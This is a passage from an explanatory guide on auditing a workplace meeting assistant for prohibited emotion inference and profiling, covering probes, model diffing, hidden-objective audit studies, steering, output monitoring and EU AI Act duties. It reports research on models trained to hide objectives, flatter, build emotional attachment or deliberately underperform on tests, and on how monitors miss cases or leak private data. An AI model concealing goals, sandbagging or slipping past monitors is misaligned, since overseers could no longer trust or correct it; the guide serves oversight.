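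Examining a model's internals requires specialists and computing time. It is most worthwhile after fine-tuning, when the developer can compare the model with its earlier version, or when other evidence conflicts. For example, paired recordings might suggest that the summaries depend on a speaker's tone while the supplier insists that they don't. Of the three invented changes to the assistant, the June retraining is the best candidate. The March trial is a separate module, and its inputs and outputs already show roughly what it does. In September, the HR adviser changed only a template and a memory setting, so comparing the weights before and after would show no difference.

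### Probes

A model represents each piece of text or sound as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at every layer. The chatbot Llama-2-Chat-13B uses 5,120 numbers per token. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something, such as a speaker's mood, from these numbers. To build one for anger, the developer would:

1. Collect recordings with known labels, such as actors reading the same sentences calmly and angrily.
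2. Play them to the model and save the activations from one layer.
3. Find a weight for each number that makes the weighted sum, s, high for angry recordings and low for calm ones. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)) turns the sum into a probability.
4. Check the probe on new speakers, then repeat the procedure for other layers.

The model itself stays the same throughout. As in the paired-input tests, the recordings should come from actors or volunteers, not from staff meetings.

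In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes to look for a chatbot's internal estimate of its user. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had an assigned age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. At the end of each conversation they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and trained the probes on the activations at its last word. The best probes classified 94% to 98% of new conversations correctly.

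The team then built a dashboard that showed these estimates to 19 people while they chatted. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education matched people's own descriptions 78% of the time. Over the whole conversation, the estimates were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). The dashboard also gave the system a new function, because it turned information inside the model into an output that people could use.

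Later work casts doubt on the high accuracy figures. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the same conversations using only short strings of words and letters, with no language model involved. It was right 92% to 98% of the time, about as often as the probes. The invented users had simply made their traits obvious in what they wrote. Garg proposes judging a probe by how much it adds to such a baseline:

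share of headroom = (probe accuracy − baseline) ÷ (best possible accuracy − baseline)

For gender, the probe scored 0.94 and the baseline 0.92. If the best possible accuracy is 1, the probe closed a quarter of the gap between the baseline and that maximum, but the gap is so small that this fraction is unreliable. Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal estimate of the user. Some other probes do pass this check. One that separated true from false statements was 97% accurate on a new set of statements, where a classifier that used only the wording did no better than guessing.

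Probes can also fail on more realistic data. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user. These probes had an F1 score of at least 0.98 (1 is perfect) on similar prompts, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 there. The study used the model's own replies to questions about the user as the correct answers, so the scores do not measure how well the model guessed people's real traits.

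### Comparing two versions of a model

A probe can find only what its builder thought to look for. After the June retraining, the developer would also want to find changes that nobody had thought of. Model diffing does this by comparing how two versions of a model process the same texts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a simple form of it:

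1. Run 10,000 ordinary web texts through both versions and save the middle layer's activations for each of the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the old version's activations from the new version's and average the result over all the texts.
3. Use the model itself to translate the average difference into the words it most resembles.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the new version's activations while it answers unrelated requests. This exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning taught it.

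One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. With the difference added, its joke about a barista and a quantum physicist opened with a "cozy cat coffee".

The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and let it ask each of 33 fine-tuned models five questions. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

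Minder and colleagues stress that these models were unusually easy to read. All the training examples for a model had something in common, and the model came to encode it even when processing unrelated text. Adding one general text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The June update would probably be closer to chat training, since team leaders rated summaries of all kinds of meetings.

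*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the training method affects how easily a habit can be found. The researchers taught small models harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The habit was still much easier to find in some models than in others, and the ranking of the methods changed from habit to habit. Habits worked into a model's regular training, the most realistic arrangement, were usually among the hardest to find. Habits picked up from another model's answers were also hard to find. One tool identified them 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models. Adding unrelated data, which had hidden the traces in the earlier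 study, made that tool less accurate in two of eight comparisons and more accurate in two others.

Test models can also give misleading results if training damaged them. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that some published test models had lost part of their ability to hold a conversation. One common inspection tool worked better on models that had kept their abilities, so results from damaged models may understate what the tool can do. The researchers also built test models that let a patient's gender, age or race influence medical answers. This behavior is closer to what an auditor would look for than a test model's fixation on submarines.

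**Comparing different models.** Simple subtraction makes sense only if the numbers mean roughly the same thing in both versions. If the supplier replaces its model with another company's, neither developer can subtract one model from the other. A crosscoder can get around this by learning a shared dictionary of features (recurring patterns in the activations) from both models at once. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that some features should describe both models and others only one, and that an auditor would inspect those that describe only one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used this method on a Llama and a Qwen model, which required 100 million pairs of activations and another language model to describe each feature.

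### Searches with a known answer

To measure how often inspections miss something, researchers train a behaviour into a model and have others look for it. The best-known trial with human teams is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Its model had learned to get high scores from the reward model that graded it during training, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One technique used was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a single model's activations down into features. In another trial, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

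Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to that behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

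| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Another model that wrote many raw texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Another model that set up many conversations in which the target wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Another model that chose the first words of many of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from the testing tool Petri | 30.9% |
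| Changes to activations intended to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to activations, but they need more control over the input than a meeting assistant gives its customers. Even the best one missed the behaviour in 42% of runs.

How a model had learned its behaviour made a large difference to the agent's success. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded with 51.3% of the models that had read documents describing the behaviour and had only mild training against confessing. It succeeded with 22.2% of those that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Tools that read or change activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the first group. On models with the stronger training against confessing, these tools made the agent slightly less successful than it was with chat alone.

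The results for individual behaviours are more useful for finding manipulation. Chatting was enough for the agent to reliably discover flattery and attempts to create emotional attachment, because the models showed both in ordinary answers. One model gave only positive feedback to employees of a particular company and treated everyone else normally. No tool that worked on activations helped the agent find this, but having the model write users' messages exposed it in 29 of 32 runs. Internal tools did help with a model biased against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder.

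All 56 models had a trained-in behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure the false-alarm rate on clean models. False alarms are a concern because the outputs of models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often included false admissions of faults, and the agent wasted time on these.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a newer method, which trains a small set of extra weights that make a model report what it has learned. The method succeeded in 59% of runs on the same benchmark, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best one that uses activations. The lead may be smaller than six percentage points, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool.

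A developer who suspects a particular behaviour could also try the method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026). It trains about 5% of the model's parameters so that the model shows the behaviour openly. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to do this faster than other models. The test worked for four of five models. It failed for one that left tasks unfinished, a behaviour that none of the five learned easily.

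**Causes are harder to find.** In all these trials the auditor had to name a behaviour, but an employer that finds biased summaries also wants to know what the bias depends on. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a rule based on one to four of the ten facts in the input. An AI agent received ten sample decisions and the output of one internal tool, and had to predict further decisions. When a model explained its decisions truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any internal tool. When it gave a false explanation or none, methods that measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. The other tools gave no reliable benefit, because they mostly picked up the facts in the input whether or not the decision depended on them.

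*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. Three tools that describe activations in words did not help an agent predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Making the edit and observing the result was more informative. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the researchers' software renamed two parameters. A full investigation of this kind cost $1 to $2 and needed no access to the model's internals.

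### Information that the product never uses

Probes for emotion recognition have the same limit. A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about the speaker's mood, but the product may never use that information.

Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, measured this gap in speech models. They used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad and whispered, so the words did not indicate the style. Probes identified the style of new speakers with 82% to 85% accuracy in each of four models, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. But the three models that were asked to describe the tone did so correctly only 20%, 23% and 54% of the time. One of them, Chroma-4B, labeled the sentence "Go to hell!" angry in all seven styles, including laughing.

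Qwen2-Audio's descriptions were right only 20% of the time, but probes could still identify the style with 78% to 80% accuracy throughout the layers that produce the answer. The information was therefore still present in those layers.

The fourth model was Whisper, which only transcribes speech. A probe on its last layer still identified the speaking style with about 83% accuracy. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) reports 57.6% accuracy for emotions in Whisper, compared with 23.7% for always choosing the most common one. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that Whisper's activations also contain information about speakers' gender and accent. An auditor who treated such findings as proof of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation would have to object to much ordinary transcription software. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes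 could also reliably tell emotions apart inside models that process only text.

For the meeting assistant, such a finding matters only if the model that writes the summary also receives the audio. Even then, asking the model about the speaker's mood won't show whether it uses the tone, because a model can react to a tone it fails to identify. One model did this in the paired-input tests on frustrated voices.

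### Changing the signal

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change it inside the model and check whether the output changes too. They first need a direction, which is a pattern of changes across the activations. One way to get it is to subtract the average activations for calm recordings from the average for angry ones. They then add it while the model processes a calm recording:

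altered activations = original activations + α × direction

The number α sets the strength of the change. If the summary of a calm meeting now describes a heated argument, the model can use this information. Removing the direction while the model processes an angry recording tests whether the model needs it.

Chen and colleagues used this method to change the chatbot's estimate of its user. The chatbot normally suggested both direct and connecting flights when asked about travel to Hawaii. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights. For each trait, they tried 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. Given a pair of answers, GPT-4 could match each answer to the setting that produced it in 93% to 100% of cases. An estimate that never appears in the output can still affect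 the advice a person gets.

Such a test needs a control, because any disturbance can change a model's answers. In tests by Holmov and colleagues, a change aimed at one trait of the user altered 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about that trait, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. In Qwen3-8B, the random change altered 27% of answers. Changing one trait in the Llama model also altered an average of 37% of its answers about other traits. A developer who altered the signal for anger could therefore also alter the one for loudness or for the speaker's sex.

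*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that changing emotion signals affected behaviour in models of every size it tested. The changes also had strange side effects, making one model produce Chinese words and another produce emoji.

If the model's output doesn't change, the developer may have picked the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examines probes that detect a trait well but whose directions don't change the output, even where another direction is known to work. Chen and colleagues found a milder form of this. The probes that detected gender most accurately changed the chatbot's answers on 80% of the questions, while slightly less accurate probes from another position in the text changed them on 93%.

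For the meeting assistant, removing the signal is more informative than adding it, because a strong artificial signal may put the model into a state that no real meeting would produce. Suppose the developer repeats the paired-input test on a large set of recordings, and the share of summaries that change is again 8 percentage points higher for anger than for the controls. Removing the anger direction reduces this excess to 1 point, while removing a control direction leaves it at 8. This would be strong evidence that the summariser uses something in the voice associated with anger.

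The control direction must be one the model uses. Otherwise, removing it will have no effect, and the comparison will look better than it is. Minder and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the difference between activations at two random points in ordinary text. Recordings of people who are excited but happy would show whether the removed signal was anger or only general agitation.

### What to ask the provider for

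An employer without access to the weights has to rely on the provider for all this, and should ask for specific results:

- the exact model version and adapter that the provider examined, and confirmation that the product runs the same ones
- after each fine-tune, a comparison with the previous version, including the largest differences that nobody could explain
- for each probe, its accuracy on new speakers in the languages the staff use, next to the accuracy of a classifier that had only the transcript
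- for each intervention, the share of the product's own summaries that changed, the same figure for a control direction, and any side effects
- the results of a blind trial on copies of the same model, some with a trained-in behaviour and some without.

The blind trial is the item a provider is most likely to leave out, and the other results are hard to judge without it. Suppose inspectors found nothing in the June update, but in the blind trial had found only four of the ten behaviours that colleagues had trained into copies of the model. Their estimated miss rate would be 60%, and with ten copies the true rate could be from about 26% to 88%. The trial also has to resemble the real update. If the inspectors practised on copies that had learned a single topic from a narrow set of documents, their success rate would probably overstate how well they would do on an update based on thousands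 of varied ratings.

The assistant's supplier may have to pass these questions on to the company that developed the model, and that company may refuse to answer. The employer should therefore first ask the simpler question of whether the summariser receives any audio. If the supplier can demonstrate that it receives only a transcript of the spoken words, nobody needs to examine its activations for tone of voice.

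## Monitoring the system in use

Every test described so far uses inputs that someone chose in advance. Monitoring looks at what the product does with its real users' input, so it can catch functions that appear only under conditions no tester recreated. In the meeting assistant, invented cases might look like this:

- **Changed settings.** The HR adviser edits the summary template. A tester who uses the default template never sees the result.
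- **New combinations of tools.** The employer approved a link to the calendar and, separately, a link to the HR system. One team uses both, and the assistant begins to write "back from sick leave" next to people's names.
- **Long conversations.** The chat window gives accurate answers for 20 messages and then starts to claim that colleagues have already agreed.
- **Rare users.** The assistant puts pressure only on people who mention debts, perhaps ten of the 2,000 staff.

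The drawback is that monitoring finds a function only after it has affected someone.

### What each signal can show

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New database fields | A score or label, from the first day the product stores it | Remarks in free text; results that stay on the supplier's servers |
| Outgoing data | Recordings going to a company with no approved role | What the recipient does with them |
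| Feature-use counts | Which team switched on a trial, edited a template or connected a tool | Changes the supplier makes behind an unchanged switch |
| Output classifiers | Remarks about mood or attitude in thousands of summaries | Wording unlike the examples the classifier learned from |
| Complaints | Outputs that surprise or hurt someone | Functions that people cannot see, or that they like |
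| Reports from workers and their representatives | How managers use an output | Uses that managers keep to themselves |

An employer can monitor fields, data flows and feature counts without reading what anyone said. Even when a transfer is encrypted, its size can indicate what it contains. An hour of speech compressed to 64 kilobits per second takes up about 29 megabytes, while its transcript takes up about 50 kilobytes. If a translation service approved to receive only transcripts starts receiving megabytes per meeting, it is probably getting the audio, which matters for the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work.

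Counts would also have exposed the HR adviser's change in September. The assistant's memory was off in August, and a month later it held about 25 new lines per employee. An administrator could see that growth without opening any entries. There is no obvious reason for it in a product approved only to transcribe and summarise.

People complain only if they notice a problem. Budapest Bank's callers could not know that software was ranking them by mood, and people often rate a misleading chatbot highly. Those who do notice also need somewhere to complain. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark still had no national supervisor, and so no complaint route, for AI Act rules that had just taken effect, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot. Denmark already had supervisors for the Act's bans.

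Employees can see how managers use a system's output, which logs do not record. If a manager opens an appraisal with "you seemed disengaged in March", the employee learns that a score may exist and may count against her. She may be afraid to mention it, or may think it was a passing remark. A union representative who hears the same phrase from four teams has better evidence and can raise it without naming anyone. In a case that did not involve AI, a trade union's complaint led to a Danish decision in September 2025 on video monitoring of staff, according to Goldschmieding (2026), in *Nytt om personvern*. The monitoring turned out to be lawful, so a complaint of this kind is a reason to investigate but does not prove a breach.

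Someone must also be responsible for acting on the signals. The first risk listed in Statens It's *DPIA Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2026) is an unclear division of roles that leaves nobody in the organisation in charge of the risks of using AI.

### The workload of an output classifier

An output classifier for the meeting assistant would be a model that reads every summary and flags remarks about people's emotions. Its builders first have to decide which remarks count. If they follow the EU ban, as summarised in *Forbudt brug af AI*, a one-page guide from Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the classifier should flag "was annoyed" but not "shook her head". It should probably not flag "said that he was annoyed" either, because the speaker named the emotion himself.

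Suppose that 50 of the month's 10,000 meetings contain an unapproved emotional inference. The classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

real alerts = 50 × 0.90 = 45

false alerts = 9,950 × 0.02 = 199

share of alerts that are real = 45 ÷ (45 + 199) ≈ 18%

If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alert, the 244 alerts take about 41 hours a month, including 33 hours on false ones. Most of this work is unnecessary if the employer only wants to know whether the function exists. Fifteen alerts chosen at random have about a 95% chance of including a real one and take two and a half hours to review.

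An employer that wants to find most of the cases can add a second check, such as a larger model that also receives the transcript and answers a narrower question, like whether the speaker named the emotion. If it confirms 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones, the workload falls by three quarters, but the two checks together miss nine or ten of the 50 cases instead of five.

The second check helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. For example, both might wrongly flag "the customer was frustrated with the delay" when the summary only repeated what a participant said. The third row of the table assumes that the second check confirms 60% of the false alerts.

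| Approach | Alerts to review | Share that are real | Real cases found, out of 50 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 244 | 18% | 45 | 41 |
| With a second check that makes different mistakes | 60 | 67% | 40 or 41 | 10 |
| With a second check that repeats many of the mistakes | 160 | 25% | 40 or 41 | 27 |
| Classifier on 500 targeted meetings only | 45 | 80% | 36 | 8 |

The last row uses the feature counts. Suppose they show that 500 meetings ran with an edited template or a trial feature, and that 40 of the 50 inferences come from those meetings. The base rate among those meetings is then 8% instead of 0.5%, and this increase improves the alerts more than the second check does.

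The other 9,500 meetings still contain ten cases. The classifier would flag nine of them but also raise 190 false alerts. The employer can have a reviewer read a random sample of these alerts. Reading 20 gives about a 60% chance of finding at least one real case, compared with only about 27% from reading 300 random summaries from the same meetings without the classifier.

The number of alerts is informative before anyone reads them. If no meeting contained an emotional inference, the classifier would raise about 200 false alerts a month, usually give or take 14. A month with 244 alerts exceeds that number by about three times the usual margin. Counting alerts by team can make the difference clearer. Two teams that hold 100 meetings between them would normally cause two false alerts, but if all 50 real cases came from those teams, their total would be about 46 alerts. The comparison assumes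 that the false-alarm rate stays constant, which it may not. In a month of redundancies, staff will probably talk more about how they feel, and the summaries will repeat it, which could cause more false alerts.

### How well deployed classifiers work

The 90% in this example is an assumption, and a real monitor may do much worse. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, checked the classifiers that Anthropic runs to detect forbidden uses of its chatbot Claude. They had a Claude model rate a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and treated these ratings as correct. They then grouped the conversations by subject and compared each group's average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

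The disagreements are more useful than the average. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The unflagged 40% and 69% are not exact miss rates, because some of those conversations may not have broken any rule and the ratings came from another model, which also makes mistakes.

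False alarms clustered in a few subjects. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with a CV, possibly because the personal details made them look like attempts to track someone. They also flagged harmless questions about network security and about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A monitor for the meeting assistant would probably also raise more false alarms in some settings, such as appraisal interviews, where people often discuss attitudes. The false-alarm rate there could be far higher than 2% even if the average were 2%.

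These classifiers date from 2024 and were built to detect something quite different from mood remarks. Still, if the employer's classifier caught only 31% of the 50 cases, it would produce about 16 real alerts and the same 199 false ones, so only 7% of its alerts would be real.

### Finding patterns without reading conversations

A classifier finds what its builders told it to look for. Clio, the tool that Tamkin and colleagues built for Anthropic and used in that check, groups conversations so that analysts can notice uses that nobody expected. It works in steps:

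1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers together.
3. Another model writes a title and a short summary for each group, again without private details.
4. The tool discards groups with too few people or conversations, and a further model removes any summary that still contains private information.
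5. Analysts browse the remaining groups, from broad themes down to narrow ones.

Clio correctly categorized 94% of 19,476 invented conversations whose subjects were known, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. Recorded meetings are much longer than most chats, but the cost of analyzing 10,000 of them would hardly deter an employer.

Grouping conversations can expose behaviour that looks innocent in any one of them. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated network, which Anthropic removed. Similarly, one line about an employee's "cautious" attitude to a reorganisation might pass as part of a meeting summary, but 50,000 lines in the same format would not.

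The question in the first step determines what an analyst can find. The employer would need to ask about the output, for instance whether the summary describes anyone's mood, attitude or reliability, and in what terms. If the question were what the user wanted, the answer would be "a summary" for all 10,000 meetings, and the tool would put them all in the same group.

Small groups are a harder problem. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. With that threshold, Clio would have deleted the March trial, which scored 20 meetings, to protect the privacy of the people scored. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

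The employer also cannot assume that the developer of the underlying model is monitoring the system for it. The published Clio results cover individual users, not business customers. A supplier would normally connect a meeting assistant to Anthropic's models through the company's programming interface. Anthropic analyses some of that interface's traffic for safety investigations, but it exempts certain organisations whose data it has agreed not to keep.

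Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes how the company let three outside institutions design their own studies in spring 2026 with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 chats, and the evaluation organisation METR received results from about 250,000 sessions with Claude's coding tool. Anthropic checked every group summary by hand before sharing it, and again excluded business customers. Outsiders can therefore now study consumer chatbot use this way, but still not workplace use.

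### How much the summaries give away

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether Clio's summaries hide individuals. They ran a local copy of the system on real public chats mixed with invented medical ones, and simulated an attacker who could add conversations to the data and read the summaries. The attacker knew only the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attack recovered the target's illness in up to 65% of cases, and its answers were almost never wrong. The model meant to remove private information failed to detect major leaks.

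An attack on the live service would be harder because the success rate fell as the number of conversations grew. The researchers accept that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on the difficulty of planting enough conversations, potentially millions. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and is exploring better filters and tighter access. It also commissioned an outside privacy audit for the 2026 pilot, whose testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider whether an outside researcher, or someone they know, could plant conversations before a study begins.

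The attack would be more realistic for an employer that built a similar tool than it is for Anthropic, because the employer's data set is small, colleagues often know each other's age and ailments, and any employee can add a meeting by recording one. The employer should therefore give the summaries to only a few people and not publish them on the intranet as anonymous statistics.

Some systems, such as URANIA, offer a mathematical guarantee instead of a series of filters. The guarantee limits how much any one person's data can change the published result. This protects the employee with the unusual illness, but it also makes it harder to detect a function that affects only a few people.

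### Monitoring for profiling means reading personal data

A monitor has to read what the assistant wrote about staff to find out whether it is profiling them, and in doing so it can perform the prohibited function itself. A list of every summary that calls an employee "negative", sorted by name, would be easier to use as a profile than anything the assistant produced. A monitor that used the recordings to check whether a mood label was correct would be inferring emotions from voices. It should look for statements about emotions in the assistant's output without checking whether they are true.

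Privacy promises may also cover only some uses of a monitor. Anthropic explains in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that Clio gives its employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses a specific individual. This statement covers research on general usage. In safety investigations, as Tamkin and colleagues explain, the company drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and can link results to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff may then read conversations the system has flagged. This arrangement is reasonable for catching abuse, but an employer that relied on the first description would misjudge what the monitor can do.

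A Danish case shows that monitoring for a good purpose still needs a legal basis. The telecoms companies TDC Net and TDC Brands filtered customers' text messages to prevent fraud. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Afslutning af tilsyn vedr. filtrering af SMS-beskeder* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the agency asked them to explain the filtering, how they stored messages and which employees could read them. Computerworld's *Jura spændte ben for løsning* (2026) reported that such filtering had stopped because it lacked a clear legal basis, and that the government wanted to change the law to let it resume.

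An employer can limit the intrusion by starting with the signals that reveal least about anyone:

- Check fields, data flows and counts first, and read text only if they give a reason to.
- Run the classifier where the summaries are already stored, and have it report a meeting number and a category, without names or quotations.
- Add an invented employee to the live system, with the settings of a real team, and read everything the assistant stores about that person.
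- Let two people outside HR and line management open the flagged summaries, log each time they do so, and delete the copies soon afterwards.
- Tell staff about the monitoring and agree with their representatives beforehand that nobody may use the results to assess or discipline them.

Testing with an invented employee is probably the most worthwhile check, because a reviewer can read that profile in full without learning anything about a real person. It will miss a function that responds only to certain people, so it cannot replace the other checks. Hiding names also has a drawback, because the employer will eventually have to find out whom the function affected.

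### What the AI Act requires

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the prohibited practices | Providers and deployers of any AI system | 2 February 2025 |
| Track and report serious incidents | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones | 2 August 2025 |
| Build in automatic logs, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
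| Monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and inform workers | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates |

The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules in the last two rows. Computerworld's *EU udskyder vigtige AI-deadlines efter pres* (2026) covered the European Parliament's part in June.

The logs must record events automatically throughout the system's life (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2025). Article 72 requires the provider to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after sale. An employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. If the employer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use of the system.

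Providers normally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, even if no one is injured.

None of this helps much with the meeting assistant. Software that only transcribes and summarises is normally not high-risk, so the Act does not require its supplier to keep logs that would show when it started doing something else. Evaluating workers' performance and behaviour is a high-risk use, and Article 25 treats a company that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one as its provider. The HR adviser's template might therefore make the employer a provider, with all the duties that brings from December 2027, without anyone there realising it.

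The Act's logging and incident duties for high-risk systems seem not to cover a banned mood score at all, because the high-risk list includes emotion recognition only where the law permits it. The European Commission nevertheless expects providers and deployers to monitor their systems for compliance with the bans. The GDPR already gives an employer a related duty to review its data protection impact assessment when the risk changes, which is hard to do without some way of noticing the change.

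### Inspections from outside

Sources differ on when authorities could begin to enforce the bans. The Future of Privacy Forum gives 2 August 2025, whereas the European Commission, in a 2026 review of the lists of banned and high-risk practices, dates the enforcement rules to 2 August 2026. They probably differ because the Act's chapter on fines took effect a year before its chapter on market surveillance.

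Denmark's government prepared early, presenting parliament in February 2025 with a bill to let supervisors demand information, carry out inspections, publish selected decisions and impose temporary bans. *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, from the digital agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, explains how the authorities divide the work. The agency supervises the bans on manipulation, exploitation of vulnerabilities, social scoring, scraping of face images and emotion inference. The data protection authority, Datatilsynet, supervises the bans on crime prediction and biometric categorisation. If the meeting assistant scored speakers' moods and also guessed their race from their voices, the employer would have to deal with both authorities.

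Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the Danish digital agency, announced in September that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices, which covered telemarketing among other sectors (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Telemarketing is a sensible place to start, since software could manipulate customers during sales calls and score the mood of the staff who make them. The agency's summary names no companies and reports no results, so the inspections are not yet evidence that breaches are common or rare.

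When the agency supervised the text-message filters under telecoms rules, it sent the companies written questions in October 2025 and closed the case with a decision in April 2026. Written questions work well for a function that a company runs deliberately, but less well for capability creep, because an employer that has not noticed that its system produces a mood score will honestly answer that it does not.

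Authorities elsewhere have found more by examining the systems themselves or what people wrote in them. The managers' notes at the Amazon site near Rome and Budapest Bank's guesses about callers' moods were in the companies' records before any inspector asked for them.

Public-sector employers are also starting to face questions about employees. Computerworld's *Disse offentlige myndigheders brug af AI er kommet under lup* (2026) reported in November that two Danish public bodies would have to answer questions about their use of AI, including data protection and employees' rights. An employer in that position could answer from its feature counts, alert totals and access logs if it had kept them. Otherwise it would have to ask its supplier, which may know little about the templates the employer has edited.

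## Judging a clean result and acting on a finding

An employer may have to tell an inspector, or its own board, that it searched the meeting assistant for prohibited functions and found none. The strength of that evidence depends on what the search covered and how often it misses a function that is present.

### What 600 clean tests allow

Suppose the employer runs 600 independent, representative test meetings through the assistant, and none of the summaries remarks on anyone's mood. If the assistant makes such remarks in a share p of all meetings, the chance of 600 clean results is (1 − p)^600. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

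(1 − p)^600 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 3 ÷ 600 = 0.5%

Doctors know this shortcut as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because no patient has been harmed yet. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use it for side effects that never appeared in their trials.

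The expected number of cases is the rate multiplied by the volume, a calculation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies to language models. At 10,000 meetings a month, a rate of 0.5% would still mean about 50 meetings with a mood remark. To lower the bound to one meeting a month, the employer would need 30,000 clean tests, as many as the meetings it records in three months.

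The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every remark. If they miss 20%, the 600 tests count as only 480, and the bound rises to 3 ÷ 480, or about 62 meetings a month. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any result of zero how thorough the methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied for how long. Audit reports often give the number of cases and the period studied, but not how thorough the methods were.

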